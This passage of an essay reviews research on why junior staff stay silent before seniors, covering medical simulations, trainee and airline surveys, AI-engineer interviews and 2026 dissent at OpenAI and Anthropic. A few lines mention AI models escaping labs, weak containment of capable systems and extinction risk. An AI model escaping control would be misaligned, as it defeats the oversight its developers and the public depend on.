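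Burtscher et al. (2020) came closer to studying rank by videotaping 39 teams of nurses, residents and consultants in simulated emergencies, where the hierarchy could change as more senior people arrived. Neither hierarchy nor leadership had a significant effect on how often nurses spoke up. But counting remarks is a crude measure, because a nurse who talks freely about blood pressure may still not tell the consultant to stop.

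There is stronger evidence that formal rank is only part of a senior's authority. Pattni, Bould and Hayter (2017), in *Gender, power and leadership*, studied 29 respiratory therapists, the staff who manage patients' breathing support. Each assisted either a male or a female anaesthetist who made wrong decisions in a simulated airway emergency. The job title was the same, but the median score for a therapist's best challenge was 4 with the woman and 3 with the man (p = 0.017). Total scores over the whole scenario were 11 with the woman and 4 with the man (p = 0.006).

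The most obvious explanation is that the therapists saw the woman as having less authority and so found her easier to correct. That would have made her patients safer, though not for a good reason. The sample was small, however, and raters knew the anaesthetist's gender when they scored the recordings. The difference might also reflect the individual actors, unless several people played each part. If the result holds, an authority gradient can be steeper or shallower than formal rank would predict, and two executives with the same title may hear quite different amounts of criticism.

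### Leaders who talk too much

A junior may also stay quiet because the senior talks so much. Tost, Gino and Larrick (2013) tested this in *When Power Makes Others Speechless*, using teams made up mostly of students. Before the task, some of the leaders wrote a few sentences about a time when they had power over someone, which was meant to make them feel powerful without giving them any more actual power.

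In one experiment, 20 teams planned a simulated climb of Everest. Team members estimated that leaders who had first written about power talked for 33% of the time, compared with 19% for other leaders. Their teams achieved 59% of their goals, compared with 76% for the other teams. In another experiment, teams of three had to solve a murder from clues divided among them, and would probably fail unless they shared what they knew. Three of the 12 teams whose leader had written about power named the right suspect, compared with nine of the 12 other teams. The writing exercise had no clear effect when the person who did it lacked the title of leader. Tost and colleagues infer that people put up with a dominating colleague only when that colleague is officially in charge.

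The last experiment tested a simple remedy. Teams of four chose between candidates for a finance job, and again each member held some of the facts. Some leaders read a short note saying that every member had something unique to contribute. Without the note, none of the nine teams whose leaders had written about power chose the best candidate, compared with five of nine teams with other leaders. With the note, about half of the teams chose the best candidate, whether or not the leader had written about power.

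This would be very relevant to the evaluator who alone knows that her team skipped a run, but there is good reason to distrust it. Many Co-Authors, a website on which Francesca Gino's collaborators report where the data in their joint papers came from, lists all three experiments as Gino's. An 18-month investigation concluded that she had intentionally committed misconduct (Pesquisa FAPESP, *Unprecedented punishment for Harvard behavioral scientist accused of falsifying data*, 2025), and Harvard revoked her tenure in May 2025 (GBH News, *In extremely rare move, Harvard revokes tenure and cuts ties*, 2025). Gino denies the misconduct and said that Harvard had blocked her from defending herself publicly (Byrne, *After Losing Tenure, Francesca Gino Maintains Her Innocence*, 2025).

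The misconduct findings concern other papers, and Many Co-Authors does not vet the answers it publishes. But writing a few sentences cut a team's success rate from 75% to 25%, which would be a surprisingly large effect even from a researcher with a spotless record. There were also few teams, and members estimated talking time from memory. Until an independent group repeats the work, the finding is best treated as a plausible idea with almost no evidence behind it.

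### What a simulation leaves out

Obstetrics residents in *Facing hierarchy* described the simulated hierarchy as palpable, even though they knew that a more senior resident was playing the supervisor. However, *Maybe I'm not that approachable* cautions that its method can't show how closely participants' actions in a simulation match what they would do at work. Actors may also fail to convey the intended manner. In *A behavioural study of obedience in health professional students*, actors who were supposed to be authoritative tended to come across as dismissive, and the staff running the sessions wondered whether a more forceful doctor would have met less resistance. A "strict" senior in a simulation may therefore be much milder than a strict senior at work.

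The most important thing these simulations leave out is the risk to a person's career. A trainee who contradicts an actor doesn't lose a reference, a visa or unvested shares, which should make people bolder in a simulation than at work. But no patient will die if they keep quiet, which removes much of the reason to object. In the cost-benefit model, both the harm from retaliation and the value of changing the decision shrink, and it is hard to say which shrinks more. The percentages from these experiments are therefore poor estimates of how many juniors would speak up in real life. The difference between two groups is more likely to carry over, because both groups faced the same artificial conditions.

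Simulations also provide little evidence about futility. The students held the instrument, so they could prevent the error themselves by refusing to cut. An evaluator who objects to a launch can't stop it herself. An encouraging chief executive might remove her fear of objecting without changing her belief that the launch date won't move.

A trainee in a simulated emergency has seconds or minutes to decide whether to speak up, while the evaluator has days. She can use that time to check her facts, find out whether colleagues agree and choose her words, which should help, but she can also put the conversation off until after the launch. An experiment that ends within an hour can't show whether the extra time makes her more or less likely to speak up.

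Finally, a scripted error has a known right answer, which the dispute over the six-day test lacks. A simulation could get closer to that dispute by staging a decision on which experts disagree. Raters would record only whether a doubt the trainee had written down privately reached the senior, and would not judge whether the trainee was right.

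## Surveys and interviews in hospitals, cockpits and AI companies

Trainees in a simulation have no career at stake, so researchers have also asked people about staying silent in their real jobs. Surveys and interviews can reach far more people than simulations, including some who build AI, and they let researchers ask why people kept quiet.

### Whom hospital trainees would correct

Martinez, Lehmann and colleagues (2017), in *Speaking up about traditional and professionalism-related patient safety threats*, surveyed interns and residents, who are doctors still in training, at six American teaching hospitals. They sent out 1,800 questionnaires and received 837 replies (47%). About half of the respondents had seen a traditional safety threat, and 71% of those said they had spoken up. Three quarters of respondents had seen unprofessional behaviour, but only 46% of those said they had spoken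 up about it. Trainees named fear of conflict as a barrier more often for unprofessional behaviour (58%) than for safety threats (42%).

The questionnaire included two imagined scenes. In one, a colleague contaminates the sterile area while inserting a catheter. In the other, a colleague keeps reading text messages during a ward round. Trainees rated how likely they would be to speak up if the colleague were a nurse, an intern, a resident or an attending (the senior doctor in charge). Murphy's *To err is human. To speak up?* reports that about nine in ten would speak up about the catheter to a nurse, intern or resident, but only about six in ten would to an attending. Just 9% would challenge an attending about the texting.

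Unlike the hospital simulations, the catheter scene changed only the colleague's rank, so the drop of about 30 percentage points is fair evidence that rank itself matters. But ticking a survey box is much easier than interrupting an attending. Trainees in Sydor's experiment who objected once and then gave the blood could truthfully have ticked "I would speak up".

Even among the 251 trainees who saw a high potential for harm to a patient, 71% would speak up to an attending about the catheter and only 20% about the texting. William Martinez, who led the research, told Murphy that people may see unprofessional behaviour as deliberate and a sign of someone's character, so they expect a confrontation.

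The texting scene may be closer to what happens in an AI lab than the sterile-area scene. An attending who contaminates a sterile area has made a slip and can correct it without much embarrassment. But a chief executive who announces a launch date that cuts a test short has made a choice, and an evaluator who objects is questioning the chief executive's priorities. This is only an analogy, since Martinez and colleagues did not study AI staff.

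Trainees who thought well of their workplace's teamwork had 1.9 times the odds of saying they would speak up about the catheter. If 60% of the other trainees said they would, about 74% of this group would say the same. Opinions of teamwork had no clear link with speaking up about the texting, but trainees who thought their workplace supported challenging unprofessional behaviour had 1.76 times the odds of saying they would. This fits the idea that juniors need explicit permission to criticise a senior, not just a pleasant team. The support is weak, because people who find it easy to speak up may rate the climate well for that reason.

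Murphy also reports that residents were more likely to speak up if they believed it would lead to meaningful change.

In 2006 Ingrid Nembhard and Amy Edmondson published a survey of 23 neonatal intensive care units. Staff in lower-status professions felt less psychologically safe, but the gap was smaller where leaders invited and appreciated other people's contributions. Inclusive leaders may well have made their staff feel safer, but staff who already felt safe may also have described their leaders more generously.

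### Questions instead of objections

*Speak up! Barriers to challenging erroneous decisions of seniors in anaesthesia* (Beament and Mercer, 2016) combined a simulation with focus groups. In the simulation, anaesthetists in their first two years of training faced a scripted error during an unexpected airway problem. They challenged it effectively, and those with an extra year's experience did so faster and better. In the focus groups, trainees with three to seven years' experience discussed what stops people from challenging seniors. Beament and Mercer sorted their answers into three themes: relationships, decision-making, and the balance of risks and benefits.

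The researchers therefore watched one group of trainees, who mostly spoke up, and asked a different group to explain silence. The themes describe what experienced trainees believe about silence in general. Focus group participants also have to give reasons, which favours the theory that silence comes from weighing the odds. If Detert and Edmondson are right that people follow rules without noticing them, participants would seldom mention those rules.

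Sur, Schindler and colleagues (2016), in *Young surgeons on speaking up*, interviewed 18 surgical residents about times they doubted a supervisor's decision. The residents felt torn between the supervisor's right to decide and their own duty to the patient. Their willingness to speak up depended on the supervisor's approachability and the department's culture, and on how much they knew, how good the evidence was and how badly the patient might be harmed. Most said they raised their concerns as questions, while some stated them directly.

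A concern is easier to raise as a question because the supervisor can treat it as a request for teaching, but the supervisor may then miss the concern. A surgeon who hears "do we usually cut this close?" may explain the technique and carry on, without realising that the resident thinks it is a mistake. If a researcher later surveyed both of them, the resident might report having spoken up and the surgeon might not remember any objection. When an evaluator asks her lead whether an earlier run covers the gap, her lead may misunderstand her in the same way. She can make this less likely by adding what she'll conclude if the answer is no.

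Eighteen interviews are enough to establish that residents do this, but not how common it is among surgeons elsewhere.

### One rung below the captain

Airlines have trained crews to speak up for decades. But Bienefeld and Grote (2012), in *Silence That May Kill*, found that 1,751 pilots and cabin crew had kept quiet in half of the situations in which they could have spoken up. Their main reasons were fear of damaging relationships, fear of punishment and operational pressure. First officers, the captains' seconds in command, and pursers, who lead the cabin crew, stayed silent most often.

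The most junior flight attendants were not the quietest, so distance in rank from the captain can't be all that matters. This may be because a flight attendant can take a worry to the purser, who may have nobody left to tell but the captain. A first officer also has to sit beside the captain for the rest of the flight. In a lab, the equivalent might be a team lead or a head of department. If so, a company that taught only its junior evaluators to speak up could miss the managers who don't pass their concerns on.

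Another possible explanation is that first officers, who have to monitor the captain's flying, notice more things that somebody ought to mention, including small ones that are easy to let pass. But Bienefeld and Grote found that different groups faced different barriers, and recommended training designed for each group.

Office workers give similar reasons. In 2003 Frances Milliken, Elizabeth Morrison and Patricia Hewlin interviewed 40 employees, most of whom had at some point kept a concern from a boss. They most often said they feared that others would see or label them negatively, which could damage relationships they valued. Rules against retaliation can't do much about this, because they can't make senior people keep liking a junior colleague who speaks up.

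### Favourable answers that hide concerns

Some surveys find little difficulty in speaking up. In *Saudi radiology trainees' insights on safety and professionalism in the workplace*, 58.1% of trainees disagreed that raising safety concerns was difficult, and 55.6% believed that doing so led to meaningful change. Speaking up may be easier in those departments. The trainees may also have answered the questionnaire more positively than they would have answered a person they trusted.

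In *Positive Ratings, Hidden Concerns* (Tamme and colleagues, 2026), employees at a global consulting firm filled in a short survey and then discussed the same themes with an AI voice interviewer. In 20% to 41% of 44 sessions, depending on how high a rating had to be to count as favourable, an employee gave a favourable rating and later voiced a substantive concern. Even in the interview, people softened their concerns and avoided questions of who was responsible. An employee can think well of a firm overall and still have a complaint, so a favourable rating followed by a concern isn't always concealment. But a lab that relies on an annual staff survey could easily overestimate how freely people speak.

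The self-reports in the hospital research that Lainidi and colleagues reviewed have the same weakness. The review's total of about 122,000 participants is also less impressive than it sounds, because a single British study supplied 60,602 of them, and roughly a quarter of the people in that study were administrative or clerical staff. The study measured voice at the level of the organisation, so it provides little evidence about who kept quiet towards whom.

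The other studies in the review are hard to combine. Some measured how often nurses speak up to their superiors, some had nurses say what they would do in an imagined situation, and others used questions from general surveys of safety culture. A nurse who raises ten small problems and hides one serious error could score highly on scales of both voice and silence, so an average across such scales would mean very little. Lainidi and colleagues conclude that researchers can't yet say which way of measuring is best.

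In most of the surveys, participants also answered only once. If silent nurses are more burnt out than their colleagues, keeping quiet may have worn them down, or they may have stopped speaking up because they were exhausted. Researchers would have to follow the same people for months to find out which came first.

### Engineers who build AI

Alessia Vlasceanu interviewed AI and software engineers in technology, finance, semiconductor manufacturing and research organisations, according to the University of Manchester's *AI engineers know the ethical risks presented by AI* (2026). The engineers readily identified problems such as inaccurate outputs and unfair automated decisions. Many said they wanted to add safeguards but felt unable to because of deadlines, box-ticking compliance and rewards for speed. The researchers call this "ethical awareness without ethical agency". Vlasceanu said the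 engineers also described workplaces where "raising concerns costs you professionally".

The university's announcement gives neither the number of interviewees nor their employers, so it's unclear whether any of them worked at a frontier lab. Some of the engineers may have asked for safeguards and been refused rather than stayed silent, though repeated refusals can lead to silence. The researchers plan a larger survey to test the findings.

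In 2023 David Gray Widder and colleagues reported on a survey of 115 people in software and interviews with 21. Insecure jobs and employers' incentives limited what these people could do about their ethical concerns, even though software engineers are relatively powerful employees. *Excuses, Excuses*, which draws on earlier studies of AI developers, argues that developers feel responsible for more than their own narrow task, but finds that they lack a strong professional community to consult about difficult choices.

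*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies, published up to August 2025, of how people in industry try to make AI fair, safe and accountable. Practitioners had become more aware of these issues but often lacked the training, expertise and organisational support to deal with them. This agrees with Vlasceanu's findings and draws on a much larger body of work. But 106 of the studies used interviews, with an average of 27 participants, and only two ran controlled experiments, so hardly any could separate the effect of a senior's behaviour from everything else that goes on in a company.

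### What frontier-lab staff have told researchers

Deng and colleagues' overview of participants gives their countries but not how many worked at frontier labs. *Enduring Disparities in the Workplace* (Abdulsalam, Hall and colleagues, 2025) reports on 796 AI professionals who completed a survey between November 2023 and March 2024. Of these, 67 (about 8%) worked at Google DeepMind, and more than half worked in academia.

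The survey covered belonging, misconduct, pay and similar matters, but not dangerous models. Respondents were broadly satisfied, though less so with how their employers dealt with feedback. DeepMind's scores were slightly better than those of other employers, but the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.08). Abdulsalam and colleagues had personally asked leaders at DeepMind, Google and Apple to encourage their teams to take part. Leaders who passed on the request may run happier teams than those who ignored it, which could have raised the scores.

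*AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports on a more recent survey of AI workers by Movchan Agency. In the survey, 82% said they had kept quiet in an internal meeting about a safety, capability or accuracy concern because speaking up felt professionally risky, and 54% had done so more than once. When asked why, 42% cited fear of being blacklisted in the industry and 40% cited fear of losing equity.

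The headline figure counts anyone who has ever kept quiet, whereas Bienefeld and Grote measured the share of occasions. The two can look very different. If a worker keeps quiet on 30% of occasions, and each occasion is independent of the others, the chance of at least one silence in five occasions is

1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.83

Workers who speak up 70% of the time could easily produce the 82% figure. Airline crew who kept quiet half the time would exceed it after three occasions.

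The 82% figure also depends on who chose to answer. If workers who had kept quiet were twice as likely as others to take part, the true figure would be about 70%. If they were five times as likely, it would be about 48%, so silence would still be common.

The wording of the question is a bigger problem. An accuracy concern might be about an exaggerated sales claim that endangers nobody, so the 82% doesn't measure silence about safety specifically. The question also covers only workers who stayed silent because speaking up felt risky. It leaves out those who expected no change, so the survey can't show whether fear matters more than the belief that speaking up is futile. "AI workers" also covers far more people than the staff of a few frontier labs.

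The consultancy Gladstone AI spoke to more than 200 experts, including employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic, for a report that the US State Department commissioned and Gladstone published in March 2024 (Perrigo, 2024, *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought, Report Says*). Speaking privately, one employee described a lax approach to safety that came from a wish not to slow down. Another thought their lab's containment measures were too weak to control the very capable systems it expected to build soon. Jeremie Harris, Gladstone's chief executive, said many of these people were struggling with the fact that they would likely lose influence over important later decisions if they went public.

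An employee with this motive stays quiet because she thinks she can change something later and wants to keep the chance. This differs from thinking it is futile to speak up, and from ordinary fear for her career. Her silence makes sense if a more important decision is coming. But the same argument will apply to the next decision and the one after it, and if she saves her influence every time, she will never use it. She could avoid this by deciding in advance which events would be serious enough to make her speak.

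These interviews can't show how often employees stayed silent inside the labs. The employees had told Gladstone about their concerns, and Harris was describing their hesitation about going public, so they may have complained freely to their managers. People who agree to talk to consultants writing for the government are also likely to be more worried than their colleagues.

A survey by AIWI, a nonprofit that works for employee protections in AI, could provide better evidence. It is open to staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. The questions cover the concerns staff could raise, the barriers to raising them, how companies evaluate those concerns and which channels exist. AIWI developed the survey with Coventry University and plans to publish a report. The survey was still recruiting in June 2026, and no results appear to have come out by early December, so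 there is no published survey that measures silence specifically among frontier-lab staff.

AIWI has to check that respondents work at a lab without finding out who they are, which is difficult. It plans to ask about small details that only insiders would know and look for conflicting answers. AIWI promises on its website that it collects no metadata, but the site also mentions monitoring metadata on how people complete the survey. A cautious employee might notice that and close the page. Employees who most fear retaliation are probably the least likely to answer, while those angriest with their employers may be the most likely. These biases work in opposite directions, and AIWI will struggle to tell which is larger unless it learns something about the people who didn't reply.

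### Reasons compared

The table lists the reasons people gave in each setting. A dash means a reason was not among the main ones.

| Reason | Hospitals | Airlines | AI companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relationships and reputation | Fear of conflict | Fear of damaging relationships | Fear of blacklisting |
| Personal cost | Risks weighed against benefits | Fear of punishment | Fear of losing equity |
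| Futility | More willing to speak if change seems likely | — | Too little authority to add safeguards |
| Pressure of work | — | Operational pressure | Deadlines and rewards for speed |
| Doubt about being right | Limited knowledge or weak evidence | — | — |
| Saving influence for later | — | — | Reported by Gladstone |

Some of these differences probably come from the questions asked. Movchan Agency asked about risky silence and so heard about risks, while the engineers Vlasceanu asked about ethics in their daily work talked about deadlines. The dash for doubt at AI companies is especially hard to believe, because evaluators without agreed standards for their tests ought to be less sure of themselves than a trainee who has just seen a senior touch something unsterile.

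The difference in what people risk by speaking up is more likely to be real. Hospital trainees mostly described trouble with the senior they were working with or with their own department. The AI workers in the Movchan survey feared losing shares and being shut out of a whole industry. A kinder manager can make a conversation less frightening but can't control whom rival companies hire.

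## Founders and dissenters at AI labs: what the cases show

Co-founders still run OpenAI and Anthropic, and both companies say their mission is to make powerful AI safe. A researcher who admires these founders might keep a concern to herself even if nobody would punish her for raising it. Experiments on charisma test parts of this idea. The public disputes at the two labs since 2023 show what some staff did when they disagreed with their leaders, though most of those people were senior, hard to replace or already leaving.

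### How admiration could keep people quiet

*The effect of charismatic leaders on followers' memory* (Engelbert, van Elk and colleagues, 2022) treats charisma as a way for leaders to signal outstanding personal qualities and so rally followers behind a shared cause. People can learn to send that signal, and *The Power and Peril of Awe in Leadership* (McGuire, McAllister and colleagues) lists twelve techniques, including metaphors, stories and an animated voice.

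A charismatic leader may inspire awe, which people feel when something overshadows them and they can't fully take it in. An awestruck evaluator might have her concern ready and still be unable to raise it with the leader. Unlike fear of retaliation, awe could silence her without a threat of punishment.

She might also identify with the leader's mission. McGuire and colleagues propose, but don't test, a theory that awe makes people think less about themselves and more about something larger. Depending partly on the leader's outlook, that may be the leader personally, which leads to hero worship, or the organisation, or humanity as a whole. In their theory, if the leader believes that one side can gain only at another's expense, followers become more loyal to the leader or the group and less concerned about everyone else. A lab founder could encourage both concern for humanity and loyalty to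 the lab by talking about humanity's future and about beating less careful rivals. The talk about rivals might make raising an objection seem like helping the competition.

Trust could have a similar effect. Engelbert and colleagues suggest that followers consider a charismatic leader a reliable source and so see no need to check what the leader says. An evaluator who assumes that the chief executive has already weighed the danger may drop her concern altogether rather than keep it to herself.

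### What the experiments found

In 2008 Jochen Menges, a leadership researcher, watched Barack Obama speak to 200,000 people in Berlin and noticed that the crowd showed hardly any emotion. He and three colleagues later studied what they called the awestruck effect. Cambridge Judge Business School's *The ‘awestruck effect’* (2015) reports that several hundred people from universities and companies in Germany and Switzerland took part.

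TED's *The dark side of charisma* (2017) describes an experiment in which students wrote about either a charismatic leader or a leader in general, then watched a film clip of a couple reuniting or of a couple losing a friend. A camera recorded their faces. Those who had written about a charismatic leader showed less emotion, whether the clip was happy or sad.

In the other experiment, students imagined that they had spent months on a demanding project for a boss and had presented it to senior management, which either welcomed the project or dropped it. Some read about a boss with a lot of charisma and others about one with little. On a questionnaire, students with the charismatic boss reported holding back their emotions more, whether the news was good or bad. Other students imagined a boss who was either attentive to them personally or not, and the attentive bosses tended to encourage them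 to show their feelings.

Neither experiment gave the students anything to report. People can hide their disappointment and still point out an error, so hiding emotion is weak evidence that someone is withholding a warning. The Cambridge summary lists reduced exchange of information among the harms of charisma, but the two experiments measured only emotion.

According to the University of Cambridge, Menges also argues that awe makes people less critical, because hiding emotion takes mental effort and leaves less for scrutinising what the leader says. Engelbert and colleagues tested a closely related prediction by showing people videos of trained actors giving a speech about climate change and sustainability in either a charismatic or a neutral style. The study was a registered report, meaning that a journal reviewed the plan before the researchers collected their data, so they could not choose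 a hypothesis to fit the results.

In their first experiment, with 100 people, those who watched the charismatic speaker were not clearly worse at spotting false statements. They did recognise fewer of the speaker's messages later. In a second experiment, with 140 people, the charismatic speaker was not clearly more persuasive. If half of the first 100 saw each style, the smallest difference in average scores that the researchers could reliably detect was about

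2.8 × √(2 / 50) = 0.56 standard deviations

This is a moderate effect, so the experiment could have missed a smaller one.

On this evidence, charisma makes people less expressive and perhaps more forgetful, but nobody has shown that it stops them from noticing errors. Researchers could test directly whether charisma keeps people silent by adapting Barzallo Salazar and colleagues' fallopian-tube simulation. The surgeon would give the same dangerous order after either an inspiring speech or a dull one.

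### Surveys in which charisma goes with more voice

Surveys of employees suggest the opposite. Zhao and Wu, in *The Relationship Between Leadership Style and Employee Voice Behavior*, combined 158 studies with about 55,000 participants. In the four studies that measured charismatic leadership, with 952 people in total, its correlation with employees speaking up was 0.40 (95% interval 0.21 to 0.56). For transformational leadership, in which leaders inspire staff to look beyond their own interests, the correlation was 0.42 across 50 studies. *A meta-analytic structural equation modeling analysis* of research in Taiwan found a similar correlation of 0.46.

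Identifying with the organisation doesn't seem to silence people in general either. *Relationship between organizational identification and employee voice* combined 40 studies and found that employees who identified more strongly with their organisation spoke up more.

These correlations probably overstate how much inspiring leaders help, partly because of the usual weaknesses of self-reports. McGuire and colleagues also point out that research on leadership styles often confuses what leaders do with how well it works. If a questionnaire rates managers as inspiring partly because staff respond well to them, those ratings will almost inevitably correlate with speaking up.

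"Voice" in these surveys also includes both suggesting improvements and warning of problems. Many questionnaires ask about the two separately, but Zhao and Wu averaged them. If an inspiring boss got many more suggestions and no more warnings, the average would still rise. Zhao and Wu also note that most of the research concerns employees and superiors in the same department. An evaluator may talk easily to an inspiring team lead she sees every day but say nothing to a famous founder she has met twice.

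### The removal and return of Sam Altman

OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman, the company's chief executive and a co-founder, in November 2023. The dispute is unusually well documented because several people involved later testified under oath. Elon Musk, another co-founder, had sued OpenAI for allegedly abandoning its nonprofit mission, and the case went to trial in spring 2026.

Ilya Sutskever, another OpenAI co-founder, was on the board that fired Altman. By then he had been thinking about his concerns for about a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. The Star's *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reports that he had discussed removing Altman with Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, "for a long time". In the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, he recalled talking to the independent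 directors, at least one of whom asked him to collect supporting screenshots. He then wrote a 52-page memo that began by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying".

Sutskever therefore wasn't silent all year. He confided in a colleague and, at some point, in directors who could act, but he kept the memo from Altman. He testified that he had been waiting until most of the board was not obviously friendly with Altman, and that he expected Altman to make the discussions disappear if he learned of them. So even a co-founder with a vote on the board waited, apparently more because he thought speaking too early would be futile than out of awe.

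Murati was concerned that Altman told one person one thing and another person the opposite, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). Helen Toner, one of the directors who removed him, testified that there was "no single cause". Fortune (2026) quotes her describing a pattern of behaviour involving his honesty and his resistance to board oversight.

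More than 700 of about 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and reinstated Altman, and he was back within five days. Sutskever also signed, and CTech reports that he testified he believed the company would be destroyed if he didn't.

The letter is poor evidence of how many employees admired Altman. Some surely did, but the board had given staff little explanation for firing him, and many had jobs and shares to protect. Sutskever's stake was worth about $7 billion by the time of the trial. Toner said in a 2024 podcast that employees were afraid to go against Altman, and that some had faced retaliation for earlier criticism. She was one of the directors the letter had asked to resign, so she is not a neutral witness. But once nine in ten employees had signed, anyone with doubts would have felt pressure to join them, because a missing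 name would attract attention.

Altman and OpenAI give a different account. In court, Altman called himself honest and trustworthy, blamed "misunderstandings" and criticised how the board had handled his removal, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. He said he had not been trying to deceive the directors. A law firm that reviewed the firing for OpenAI concluded in 2024 that trust between Altman and the board had broken down, and that the board had not acted out of concern about product safety or the pace of development.

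KTVU's *Live updates* (2026) reports that the jury sided with OpenAI within two hours. But the verdict was on Musk's claims against the company, and it doesn't settle whether Altman misled his directors.

If the law firm was right, this wasn't a case of people hiding a specific danger, although Sutskever testified that Altman's conduct was not conducive to creating safe AI. The case is more useful as evidence of how hard it is for people just below a founder to challenge him. Morrison and Milliken describe how colleagues turn one episode into a general rule. Junior staff who watched the board try to remove the chief executive and lose within a week could easily have concluded that objecting was futile, though nobody seems to have asked them.

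### Open dissent in 2026

By 2026 lab employees were criticising their companies much more openly. In July, staff at several frontier labs published a letter calling for ways to control the pace of AI development (Center for AI Safety, *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*). *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports more than 1,300 signatures, including those of senior researchers at OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) gives "more than 1,000" for what appears to be the same letter.

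The July letter is better evidence of what its signers believed than the 2023 letter supporting Altman. Almost everyone at OpenAI signed the 2023 letter, so refusing took some courage. Only a minority of the labs' combined staff signed the July letter, so signers stood out. But joining 1,300 others is much safer than objecting alone, because a company can't easily punish that many people. The July letter also asked for a general policy rather than challenging a particular release.

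In September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning that AI companies were "gambling with our lives". He was 27 and had spent three years on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Anthropic Researcher Jacob Coxon Resigns, Warning Labs Are Racing Toward Uncontrollable AI*. He had spent most of that time at OpenAI and only four months at Anthropic, where SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic researcher’s resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (2026) places him on the pretraining team.

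His shares in Anthropic would have begun to vest two months later. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he told Axios' *Scoop* (2026). He still had shares in OpenAI, so he could afford the sacrifice more easily than most people new to a job could.

Although Curi writes that Coxon attacked Anthropic's safety practices, Coxon told Axios that he had not seen the company compromise safety to keep up with competitors. He feared that the race would push it to cut corners in future. So he doesn't seem to have been afraid to report a particular flaw. He objected to the company's whole strategy, which a memo to a manager was unlikely to change.

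Two colleagues who still worked at Anthropic publicly supported much of what he had said. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science work, wrote that he put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%, and that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, which means getting AI far more capable than humans to reliably do what humans intend. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote that companies keep building AI because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

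Awe of a founder does not silence everyone at Anthropic, since both posts were written. Identifying with the mission may have a subtler effect there. Coxon described staff who understand the dangers but are locked in a race because they think no rival would be as responsible. He also thought that "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China helped justify pushing ahead. This resembles the loyalty that McGuire and colleagues expect when a leader sees the world as a contest. People can discuss the danger freely and still not object to the next training run, because they believe stopping would hand the lead to someone worse. They may be right about that, but specific concerns, such as that a test was too short, could still go unheard in a lab where everyone talks about extinction.

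Marks also wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are." If so, some juniors keep quiet because they are less worried. But Marks leads a team, and if juniors hide their worries from people like him, he would underestimate their concern. An anonymous survey that recorded rank could show whether juniors are less worried or are hiding it.

David Robinson, who had led the writing of the safety reports that accompany OpenAI's major launches, resigned soon afterwards and argued in *The Atlantic* that the company's culture was broken. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), which draws on TechCrunch's account of the essay, reports that he had been there for three and a half years and counted himself among its longest-serving employees. He wanted AI companies to run like nuclear plants or busy airports, with several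 layers of protection against human error. He wrote that he never met a colleague at OpenAI who had worked on aeroplane or reactor safety.

Robinson considered staying to fight for changes in staffing and culture. He wrote that he and his colleagues were "so busy sprinting" that they seldom had time to consider big changes. Airline crews and AI engineers also blamed work pressure for their silence. It can keep people quiet even when they aren't afraid to speak up and don't think it would be futile. Someone who is always finishing the next launch report may never find time to ask whether the reports are good enough.

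OpenAI replied that it was improving its safety measures, including security, monitoring and work with outside evaluators, and that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. It did not say whether staff had time to question decisions, which was the more interesting part of Robinson's complaint.

In October Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, urged staff who put safety first to leave the frontier companies. A wave of resignations might pressure the labs to change. But it would also remove many of the people most likely to raise objections internally, leaving the remaining junior researchers with fewer sympathetic senior colleagues to approach.

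### Researchers who changed company policy

Curi's account is the best evidence that lab staff are not generally silent. She describes a small group of elite researchers who challenge executives and have shifted company policy. Researchers and other employees told her they had helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation towards working with state lawmakers. The company recently backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last minute, a California bill on independent audits. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, dropped plans to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had openly criticised.

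It is uncertain how much of this the researchers caused. People tend to overestimate their own influence, and Curi's sources close to the companies say that executives were also responding to a political backlash and to scrutiny of safety incidents. An OpenAI spokesperson welcomed internal debate but said that what the company sees in its own technology ultimately drives its policy. Still, an executive who cancels a donation after his own researchers attack it probably knew about their criticism.

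These researchers are in a very different position from a second-year evaluator. The best are so scarce that competition between labs has driven some pay packages into the hundreds of millions of dollars. An OpenAI investor told Curi that chief executives have to prioritise safety and embrace regulation to keep these researchers, who are much like the star in the cost-benefit model who gains by speaking up.

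Some subjects are also easier to dissent on than others. Anyone can criticise a political donation using facts from a newspaper, but an evaluator who thinks a test was too short can hardly explain why without describing confidential results. The day before Curi's article appeared, OpenAI dismissed three employees for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. So even a company whose researchers argue about regulation on social media may hear very little from them about its own tests.

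### Who spoke, and from what position

The table compares the people in these cases.

| Person | Position | How the criticism came out |
|---|---|---|
| Sutskever | Co-founder and director of OpenAI | Memo to directors, later testimony |
| Murati | Chief technology officer of OpenAI | Recorded testimony, after leaving |
| Hubinger | Leads alignment science at Anthropic | Public post while employed |
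| Marks | Leads a safety team at Anthropic | Public post while employed |
| Robinson | Led launch safety reports at OpenAI for part of his three and a half years there | Essay after resigning |
| Coxon | Member of Anthropic's pretraining team for four months | Public post on resigning |

The two people who posted under their own names in 2026 and kept working both led teams. Coxon, the most junior of the six, spoke as he left. This fits the theory that only staff who are hard to replace can speak out, but six people are too few to conclude much from.

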